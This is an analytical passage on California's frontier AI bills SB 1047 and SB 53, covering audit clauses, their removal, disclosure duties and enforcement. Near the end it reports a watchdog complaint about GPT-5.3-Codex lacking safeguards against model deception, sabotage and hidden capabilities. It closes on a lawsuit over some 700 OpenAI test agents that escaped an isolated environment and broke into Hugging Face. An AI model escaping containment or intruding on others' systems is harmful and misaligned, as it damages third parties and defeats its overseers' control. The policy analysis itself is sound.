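In September 2024 more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also urged Newsom to sign the bill. In an earlier letter, which appears at the start of the committee's June analysis, employees had asked companies for more openness. That letter did not concern SB 1047, but its complaint that companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks helps explain why some insiders wanted a law. The complaint supports outside inspection, but also whistleblower protection, which SB 1047 also contained.

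### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the changes took account of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. A comparison of Anthropic's main requests with the final bill supports this judgment.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
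|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Partly done: the main fines required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Done |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Done |
| Stop requiring precise test plans before training | Done |
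| Set a minimum cost for fine-tuned models | Done, at $10 million |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Not done |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not done: the limit stayed at 72 hours |

The change to enforcement answered Anthropic's main argument, that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. If the state fined companies for choosing the wrong ones, it might lock the industry into poor practices. Anthropic preferred to let developers choose and hold them liable if a bad choice led to a catastrophe. That approach relies on the threat of liability, but the damage from a catastrophe may exceed what any company could pay.

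The amendments also replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk with a duty to take "reasonable care". Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill explained "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it did not mean certainty. Lawyers could better predict the meaning of "reasonable care" because courts have long applied it.

The amendments kept the audit and made it stricter. Audits would start earlier, and the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the bill's sponsors, lists binding rules for auditors among the changes. Legislators may have wanted regular outside checks to make up for losing the Frontier Model Division and most fines before harm occurred. A simpler explanation is that the companies they were negotiating with had asked for other changes.

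The concessions did not satisfy the trade groups. In a coalition letter asking for a veto, CCIA (2024) dismissed the amendments as changes "at the edges" and repeated that developers would be liable for models that other people built from theirs. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that supporters had accepted amendments in good faith, but still objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) warned of damage to innovation, the state's economy and national security.

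The bill passed the Assembly by 48–16 and the Senate by 30–9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Senate's vote was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's was six short of the 54 needed.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) gave his reasons for the veto on 29 September in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security. He objected to the bill's criteria for selecting targets and to the evidence behind the bill.

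Newsom first argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could therefore give the public a "false sense of security". This was almost the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the bill would burden too many small companies. Newsom could not easily have satisfied both concerns, since a law that covered small but dangerous models would have to apply to at least some small developers.

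The size argument is about which developers should have duties, and a legislature can require audits of any group it chooses. Despite that argument, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He did not apply his phrase about false security to audits, though one could. A clean report on a weak protocol might reassure people who should be worried, but a developer's unaudited account of its own safety could do the same.

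Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Supporters could reply that a general-purpose chatbot has no single setting, since one user may ask it for a recipe and the next for help with a pathogen. If the legislature had accepted Newsom's point, it might have moved some duties from developers to the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use their models. The state could still have required audits, but auditors would have had different clients and examined different records.

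Newsom's call for evidence comes closest to a case against auditing. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant a study of how AI was developing and what dangers followed. Without such evidence, an auditor would have had little basis for deciding whether a developer's precautions amounted to reasonable care. The same point follows from Lofgren's and Andreessen Horowitz's criticisms.

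Checking whether a company followed its own protocol needs much less scientific agreement, and Newsom himself wanted companies to have protocols. Audits might have produced some of the evidence he asked for, since auditors would have seen test records that the public could not. The audit rules could also have changed over time, because the bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue new ones every year.

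Newsom also did not mention open models, the shutdown duty or developers' liability, all of which opponents had stressed. A veto message need not list every reason, so he may have had doubts about audits that he left out. But nothing he wrote rules out audits, and his demand for enforceable consequences gives some support to requiring them, since they would have helped the state discover violations.

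Reactions to the veto split along the same lines as the earlier debate. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the decision and repeated that rules should be based on empirical data and made by the federal government. Newsom had accepted only the point about empirical data. In a press release from Wiener's office, California Senate District 11, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the bill would mostly have required developers to have a policy, publish it and follow it.

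In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) began its analysis of SB 53 by quoting Newsom's demand for empirical grounding. In the same analysis, it proposed adding an annual third-party audit to the bill, so it evidently did not read the veto as a rejection of audits.

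## The 2030 audit clause in SB 53 and its removal

SB 53 had no audit requirement when Wiener introduced it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one in July 2025, justifying it mainly by the report that Newsom's Working Group had published a month earlier. The bill no longer had the requirement when Newsom signed it.

### The Working Group's case for outside assessment

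The Working Group supported publication but thought it was limited because developers can disclose only what they know. In passages quoted by the Assembly committee, the group wrote that developers alone are "simply inadequate" at fully understanding a new and fast-moving technology. It called outside risk assessment essential for gathering evidence about the dangers and giving developers a reason to make their models safer.

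The group noted that developers and their contractors were already evaluating the risks of some prominent models, and argued that people without ties to the developers could add a great deal. Thousands of them are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs. Their backgrounds and professions are also more varied, so they may notice harms that a company's staff overlook. They are also independent, with no "commercial and contractual entanglement" with the developer.

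The group cited the energy industry, whose own simulations had predicted serious and possibly irreversible harm, and argued that independent assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage. It also expected verification to improve competition between AI companies by making it easier to identify those that cut corners.

Most of this is an argument for letting many outsiders test models, which is different from making each developer hire an auditor. In the pathogen example, the outsiders would think of questions that the developer had missed, while a compliance auditor would check whether the developer had asked the 200 questions it promised. A single audit firm also lacks the number and variety of testers that the group valued. It is less independent too, because the developer hires and pays it, and the group wanted to avoid that kind of contractual tie.

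The group did write that outside verification could help companies "demonstrate compliance with best practices", which is closer to an audit. But it did not propose a legal duty to hire an auditor in any of the passages the committee quoted. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, later called third-party auditing of safety plans one of the report's top recommendations. That fairly describes the committee's reading of the report, but it goes further than the quoted passages.

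The committee cited the Working Group's motto, "trust but verify", as a reason for audits. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and other groups had cited the motto in a letter supporting the bill before it included an audit requirement. The letter listed four of the Working Group's recommendations that SB 53 would carry out, on risk management, test results, incident reports and whistleblowers. The audit requirement therefore seems to have been the committee's idea, although Wiener agreed to it.

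People who commented on the Working Group's draft in March 2025 had also said that third-party evaluation was immature and lacked standards and a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. The group noted that some commenters called these evaluations "audits", although a compliance audit depends much less on a science of measurement.

### What section 22757.16 required

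The committee's proposed section 22757.16 was much shorter than SB 1047's audit provision. It would have required every large developer to retain an "independent third-party auditor" at least once a year from 1 January 2030. That version of the bill set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $100 million.

The auditor would have had to assess whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety and security protocol, and to list any substantial failures during the past year. The clause did not define "substantially". An auditor would probably have excused a developer for asking only 198 of the 200 pathogen questions in its protocol, but probably not for having a single biologist grade half the answers when the protocol required more than one.

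The auditor would also have had to list any part of the protocol that was too unclear to check. If a developer had promised "appropriate testing", for example, the auditor could have reported that nobody could tell whether the developer had kept that promise. SB 1047 tried to prevent vague promises by telling developers how to write them. SB 53 also told developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", and the audit clause would have added a second safeguard.

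The clause would not have required the auditor to judge whether the protocol was good. The committee wrote in its explanation of the amendment that auditors would also evaluate whether developers used "appropriate methodologies" to reduce catastrophic risk, but the clause itself does not require this.

This narrower assignment avoided the disputes about "reasonable care" that would have been likely under SB 1047. But if a company's plan was undemanding, the state would have learned little about safety at that company from the audit.

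The developer would have had to give the auditor all the materials it produced to comply with the act and any others "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. As in SB 1047, this wording seems to cover access to documents more than use of the model. The auditor would have had to employ or contract with at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in foundation model safety.

The public would have learned very little from the audits. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days of finishing. The Attorney General could have shared the summary with the governor, the legislature, or state and federal agencies, but the public could not have obtained it through the Public Records Act. The public would have had only the Attorney General's annual report, which could use the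 summaries only in anonymised and aggregated form, so a reader who learned that one of a handful of companies had broken its own protocol would not have known which one.

The Attorney General's position was also weaker than under SB 1047, which would have let the office ask for the unredacted report. Under SB 53 the state would have relied on the auditor's summary unless it went to court. The clause required the summary to "fairly present" the outcome of the audit and prohibited auditors from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting a material fact in either document. An auditor could therefore have broken the law by summarising a good audit carelessly, but probably not by carrying out a careless audit and summarising it accurately.

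| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2030 |
| Standard | All the duties in section 22603, including "reasonable care" | Substantial compliance with the developer's own protocol |
| Vague protocols | Developer must make its promises checkable | Auditor must also report unclear passages |
| Auditor's qualifications | None specified | One compliance expert and one technical expert |
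| Publication | Redacted report | None, apart from anonymised information in a state report |
| Attorney General receives | Redacted report, and the full one on request | High-level summary |
| Rules for auditors | Binding state rules, renewed every year | None |
| Fine for skipping an audit | None without harm or imminent danger | Up to $10,000 if unknowing, up to $100,000 if knowing, and more if it created a serious risk |
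| Fine for an auditor | Up to $50,000, then $100,000, with a $10 million limit for related violations, though the drafting left the first amount in doubt | Up to $10,000 |

SB 53 dealt with skipped audits better than SB 1047 did. A company that knowingly skipped one could have been fined even if nobody was hurt, which SB 1047 did not allow. The fine was small, though. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $100,000 is 0.1% of annual revenue, and the audit itself might have cost more. A developer that unknowingly missed the deadline and created no serious risk would have had 30 days to correct a first violation without paying a fine.

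Fines for auditors were capped even lower, at $10,000. A higher fine might have deterred deliberate lies, but not the tendency of an auditor to ask few questions because she hopes to be hired again. Like SB 1047, the clause did not define independence or limit how long a developer could keep the same firm.

SB 53 also gave no agency the power to write rules for auditors. Firms would have had until 2030 to develop common methods, but if they had not, nobody in the state government would have been responsible for supplying them.

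### The four-year runway

The committee argued that the public should not rely on developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher should not let students grade their own exams. It also thought that it should not take a catastrophe to hold developers accountable. But it accepted that there might not be enough qualified auditors, a concern that critics had also raised about three other California bills, AB 1018, SB 420 and AB 1405.

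Its answer was to delay the requirement rather than drop it. The committee called the delay "a four-year runway for market readiness" and described it as industrial policy, in which government encourages a market that serves the public but would not grow unaided. A firm deciding in 2026 whether to train AI auditors would have known that the law would bring it customers in 2030.

The market arguably needed less time. Accounting and law firms already employ people who check whether companies follow their own procedures, and the clause let them bring in technical experts under contract. They would also have had few clients. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies covered by the final law's main duties: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The July version had a lower revenue threshold and might have covered a few more, but the state would still have needed only a handful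 of audits a year.

The doubts that the committee cited were also mostly about evaluating models, which is harder than checking records, as the auditors would mainly do. The committee quoted these doubts from comments on the Working Group's draft and treated them as evidence about the auditors. Judging whether enough people can do either job requires measurements of supply, which the committee did not provide.

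A long delay can also defeat its own purpose. Few firms will invest in 2026 for revenue that starts in 2030, especially if they suspect that the legislature will change its mind, as it did within weeks. Lawmakers elsewhere might have concluded from California's clause that the matter was already being dealt with. The committee's analysis cited a projection that by 2030 some models would use 10,000 times as much computing power in training as models did in 2023. Developers would have released several generations of models before the first audit.

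One argument for the delay is that the first developers to publish protocols under the law would have needed time to find out which of their promises were workable. Anthropic made a similar point about its own policy in 2024. An auditor in 2026 might have spent much of her time reporting unclear passages in the protocols, although those reports would also have been useful.

The committee also pointed to the RAISE Act, a bill on the same subject that both houses of New York's legislature had passed. In July the committee said that RAISE required independent audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference between RAISE and SB 53. In September it compared the bills again but did not mention audits in New York, so this precedent may have been weaker than the committee first thought.

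### The removal

The committee passed SB 53 with the audit clause by 10 votes to none. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which placed it on the "suspense file", a list of bills it either releases to the full Assembly or holds back. The committee makes these decisions in secret, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It announced the results on 29 August at a hearing that covered 261 bills, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025).

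Legislators probably dropped the audit clause at this stage. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, corrected on 5 September, reported that they had dropped the clause the previous week and amended the bill "last Friday" (29 August). The amended text appeared in print on 2 September, and a second, longer set of amendments followed on the Assembly floor on 5 September.

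The floor amendments sent the bill back to the privacy committee on 8 September, according to the legislative tracking service FastDemocracy (2025). The committee explained that the amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and it listed the audit first. Comparing its list with opponents' July letters gives some idea of whose concerns these were. The letters came from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce.

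| Change by September | Had opponents asked for it in their July letters? |
|---|---|
| Removed the audit | No |
| Raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million | No, the coalition opposed tests based on a company's size |
| Excluded foundation models below the computing threshold | Largely, as the coalition wanted a focus on frontier models |
| Replaced the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered with advice from the Department of Technology | The coalition objected to the power |
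| Folded "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" | The coalition wanted simpler, unified terms |
| Exempted risks from information that is already public | Yes, the coalition |
| Simplified the required disclosures | Yes, both |
| Exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith | Partly, as the coalition wanted liability only for intentional or reckless ones |
| Cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million | No, the text they had read gave no amount |
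| Removed contractors from whistleblower protection | Partly, as the coalition objected to calling them employees |
| Sent internal-use risk assessments to the state in confidence | Not specifically |
| Overrode local rules on frontier models | No |

The amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. However, the opposing coalition did not get the 60 days it had requested to correct violations before any penalty. The final bill removed even the 30 days that the July text allowed for some violations.

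The letters responded to the text of 8 July, which did not contain the audit, so they could not have objected to it. The coalition's next letter, on the text of 5 September, thanked Wiener for the recent amendments. The part that the committee printed does not mention audits, but the clause had been removed by then, so opponents had no reason to complain about it. The coalition's two letters therefore don't show whether it opposed the audit.

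### Who asked for the deletion

Nobody has said publicly who asked the legislature to remove the audit. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes resulted from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Mebust said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener talked with the trade group TechNet. When the reporter asked why individual edits were made and who was involved, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details.

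Nobody mentioned the deletion at the hearing on 11 September, which would have been a natural occasion to explain it. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that Wiener went through the main changes, including the new revenue threshold, the weaker role of the Attorney General and the $1 million penalty, but left out the audit. He may have been concentrating on the floor amendments that had brought the bill back to the committee, although the revenue threshold he mentioned dated from the earlier round.

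Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had written the clause, did not raise it either. She praised the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. In its July analysis, the committee had written that the bill's aims would "necessarily require third-party verification", but it now approved the bill without such a requirement by 12 votes to 1.

Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the "most recent final round" of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. He said they brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations. His testimony is good evidence that the administration helped shape the amendments of 5 September, but weaker evidence about the removal of the audit, which legislators had probably cut a week earlier. His claim about the recommendations is also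 hard to apply to that removal, since the committee had called outside auditing a key element of the Working Group's report.

OpenAI had proposed a broader change in a letter to Newsom on 11 August, according to Transformer. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested treating a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under this proposal, a qualifying company could have avoided the California audit along with SB 53's other duties. In the passage Transformer quotes, Lehane does not ask the state to remove the audit for everyone. The final bill did not adopt the proposal in this form, but it let the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of its own incident reporting if the federal rules were at least as strict.

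Transformer reported that companies mostly made their complaints privately, in Wiener's office, where they objected to paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. It also cited a Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party over the previous year. Two new political action committees meant to resist AI regulation appeared in August, one set up by Meta and the other backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Google took no public position on the bill. At the hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had not taken positions, and Wiener said he could not speak for them.

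An audit would have added paperwork and given outsiders access to confidential material, so companies with these complaints had reasons to oppose it. The committee's phrase about opposition concerns makes it likely that someone in industry did. But the administration or the Appropriations Committee could have wanted the clause removed for other reasons, such as doubting that there would be enough auditors or wanting to shorten the bill before the final votes. Cost to the state is a less convincing explanation, because developers would have paid for the audits and the Attorney General would have received only short summaries.

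### Anthropic's endorsement

The committee's July analysis does not list Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, but its September analysis does. Anthropic was the only large developer to support the bill publicly. The company may have waited until the audit clause was removed, but the timing fits several other explanations equally well, since the bill changed in many ways during those weeks.

In the letter that the committee printed, Anthropic did not mention audits. It preferred federal regulation but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said that SB 53 would legally require practices that it and several competitors already followed, and that without such a law, companies might face growing pressure to cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete. Anthropic also approved of the bill's lighter treatment of small companies.

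Anthropic said that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, unlike the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had damaged the previous year's effort. But the July audit clause was hardly a technical mandate, since auditors would have checked developers only against their own written promises. The clause also addressed Anthropic's 2024 complaint that outsiders could not verify whether companies followed their safety plans.

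Anthropic wrote that companies would now be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, or face monetary penalties. Someone has to discover a breach before it can be penalized, and Transformer argued that without the audit this would depend almost entirely on an insider choosing to speak up. It called what remained more "trust" than "verify". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project defended the bill on other grounds, telling the San Francisco Public Press that its transparency requirements were "evidence-generating policy", meant to show legislators where to regulate next.

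## Published frameworks and transparency reports under SB 53

Without the audit clause, the public must rely mostly on developers for information about their safety work under SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed by Newsom, requires several documents and requires more of large companies than of small ones.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who reads it |
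|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
| Changed framework, with a justification | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Large frontier developers | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
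| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services |

### What the documents must contain

A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
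- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
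- making sure that staff carry out the plan
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

A developer has to cover every required subject, but it decides what to say about each. It would struggle to defend a framework that ignored biological weapons, since expert-level help with them is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. But it may decide whether to ask a model 200 questions about pathogens or 20, and how many useful answers are too many. The July drafts would also have required developers to describe their plans "in specific detail", a phrase the enacted text omits.

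Developers also have some control over when they must report. They must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its framework. A company that sets a high threshold could release several updates under one report. It would still have to publish the criterion, so critics could object to it.

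Much of the basic transparency report is ordinary product information, with little about danger. A small frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer's transparency report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer could probably write that a model stayed below its limit for help with pathogens without disclosing how many useful answers the model gave. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

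These duties begin when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model used only by the company's own staff needs no transparency report, however capable it is. Sharing a model with an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release either. The summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the Public Records Act, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law requires the office to review the incident reports it receives from developers, but it doesn't require the office to review these summaries.

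### Outside evaluators and blacked-out passages

SB 53 mentions third parties in its requirements for both the framework and the transparency report, but a developer meets its duty if it truthfully states in each document that it relies entirely on its own staff. Readers might think less of the company, and some customers might ask questions.

The word "extent" is also vague. The law does not require a developer to name its evaluators, state who paid them, describe their access or publish their findings. A developer could report that an outside laboratory "took part in biological testing" whether the laboratory spent two months with the model or one afternoon.

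The outside review that remains in the law concerns model evaluation. An outside laboratory may test whether a model helps with pathogens without learning what the developer promised to do about it. The July 2025 clause would have required someone outside the company to compare the developer's conduct with its plan, but the enacted law gives no outsider that job.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted protocols and audit reports. SB 53 contains no similar right, so the office would presumably have to open an investigation and use its general subpoena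 power.

SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the redacted information. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require developers to keep their test questions, settings and grading sheets, so an investigator looking into a model two years after its release may find the final score but no records to check it against.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish its framework. The duty to comply makes the company's own promises legally binding, although the state never approves them. A developer that promises to test a model with 200 questions and asks none has broken California law, even if the model proves harmless.

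SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It applies outside the required documents too, so it could cover a blog post or an executive's interview. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

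This exemption does not cover the duty to comply with the framework. Suppose a manager announces that all the pathogen tests are complete because a normally reliable colleague told her so, but the colleague was wrong. The announcement would probably be excused. The developer would still have released a model without the tests it promised, and the state could seek a penalty for that. If the manager had made the announcement without asking anyone, her sincerity alone would not have excused it.

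The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law does not explain how to count violations, which could matter more than the limit. A court might treat a release without 200 promised questions as one violation, or it might also count each misleading statement about the release as a separate violation.

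SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report, or lies about catastrophic risk, violates SB 53 but faces no fine under it. The Attorney General would have to rely on another law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

### Who would notice a skipped test?

In a hypothetical case, a large developer's published plan promises to ask its models the 200 pathogen questions before every release. When a competitor announces a new model one March, the developer rushes out its own without asking any of them. Nobody is hurt, and the developer resumes the tests before its next release.

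Under SB 1047, that year's auditor would have checked the test records against the release date and found none for this model. The auditor would have listed the violation in the audit report, and the developer would have published a redacted copy and sent it to the Attorney General. But if the developer had hired the auditor in December, the report might have appeared more than a year after the release. A senior officer would have faced the problem sooner. The officer's statement of compliance was due within 30 days of the release and had to describe the result of the pre-release assessment, so the officer would have had to admit that the tests were missing, leave that out or lie.

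Under the 2030 clause, an audit would have caught nothing before 2030. If the developer had skipped the tests in March 2030, the auditor would have been entitled to the same kind of records and would almost certainly have called the lapse a substantial failure. The Attorney General would have received a high-level summary within 30 days of the end of the audit, perhaps early in 2031. The public might have learned from the state's annual report that a developer had broken its protocol, but not which one.

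Under SB 53, whether and how soon the public learns that a developer skipped the biology tests in its framework depends on what its transparency report says. If the developer admits it skipped them, the public learns this on the day of release, long before an auditor would have reported it. If the developer lists its other tests and leaves out biology, a careful reader who compares the report with the framework could notice within days. But the developer might write only that it assessed the model under its framework and found the risks acceptable. That statement would be false or at least misleading, and it would read the same as a true statement from another company.

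Employees, such as the biologists who had no answers to grade, are the most likely to know the truth. One of them could tell the Attorney General, and SB 53 protects some employees who do. Otherwise the lapse might come to light only during an investigation of something else, or not at all. SB 53 therefore exposes a candid developer's lapse faster than an audit would, but gives a dishonest developer a better chance of escaping notice. An auditor would also have had trouble detecting forged records, but forging them takes more people and carries more risk than writing a vague sentence.

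A plan that promises only "appropriate biological testing" raises a different problem, because nobody can tell what would violate it. SB 1047's auditor could have reported the wording as a violation, and the 2030 auditor would have had to list it as too unclear to assess. Under SB 53, anyone can see the weakness once the developer publishes the framework. The Attorney General could argue that the description is too thin to meet the law's requirements, but would struggle to prove that the developer broke its promise. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since the state can enforce any precise number they include.

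Suppose the developer asks all 200 questions but mistakenly tests a version of the model that refuses more requests than the one it releases. It counts two useful answers and reports that the model is safe. SB 1047's auditor might have spotted the mismatch, because the developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The 2030 auditor would have had grounds to object only if the protocol promised to test the version for release. Neither auditor would have had to run the questions again. Under SB 53, an outside evaluator or an ordinary researcher might try similar questions on the released model and get far more help than the report suggests. The developer could then defend its false statement as an honest and reasonable mistake. Publication is more useful here than a check of the files because it gives outsiders a claim they can test, but only if they have the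 skill and access to do so.

### Changing the promise

In SB 53's findings, the legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The law made the frameworks binding but let developers revise them.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for adding safeguards as its models become more capable. Transformer reported that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

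SB 53 does not prevent a change of this kind. If a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need permission. The law sets no standard for the justification. A company could justify the change by writing that its competitors had not made the same promise, and if this was true, the state would have no obvious ground for objecting.

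SB 53's rule on justifying changes applies to whatever document the developer uses as its frontier AI framework. A company may keep a separate voluntary policy with stricter promises than the law requires, and it could loosen that policy without giving a justification under SB 53. The ban on misleading statements would still apply if the company kept describing its old safeguards as though they were in force.

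Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it feared that competition would push companies to cut back their safety work. The disclosure rule makes such cuts more visible and perhaps more embarrassing. It may also discourage developers from making ambitious promises, such as a promise to pause, because they would have to retract them publicly if they changed course.

In the skipped-test example, the 30-day period for publishing changes could make a violation hard to establish. A developer could decide on Monday to drop the pathogen tests, release the model on Tuesday and publish the changed framework three weeks later. It could argue that it was complying with its current framework on the day of release, although the public could still read only the old one. The Attorney General might reply that a promise stays in force until the developer publishes its replacement, but the law does not settle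 the point. Even on the developer's reading, the decision must have come before the release, and only someone with access to internal documents could check that.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

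Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that this was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They are meant to guard against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

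OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had explained that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

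The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world's benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the new model fell short. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

In this dispute, publication allowed an outside group to do part of an auditor's work. The group compared OpenAI's promise with its account of a release and raised a specific objection within days. It could do this because OpenAI had published both documents and did not claim to have applied the safeguards in question. If OpenAI had wrongly claimed to have applied them, the group would have found no discrepancy between the documents.

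The Midas Project could not settle the matter, however. A compliance auditor could have looked for earlier drafts, emails or minutes showing how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before they knew the model would reach the high category. If they had always read it as the company later did, OpenAI's defence would be much stronger. The auditor could also have seen the results of the indirect tests, but might have been no better able than OpenAI to judge whether they measured autonomy well.

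It is also debatable whether OpenAI clarified its framework or changed it. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes but not clarifications. A company that explains an awkward passage when it releases a model therefore has an interest in calling the explanation a clarification, even if it sincerely believes that it is one, as OpenAI may well have.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. This is normal for prosecutors, but it means the public can't tell whether the state examined the complaint and found it weak, or never examined it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law required so little. He described its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan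 of your choice" and be honest about it.

### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

California did sue OpenAI nine months later, over a different event and under older laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

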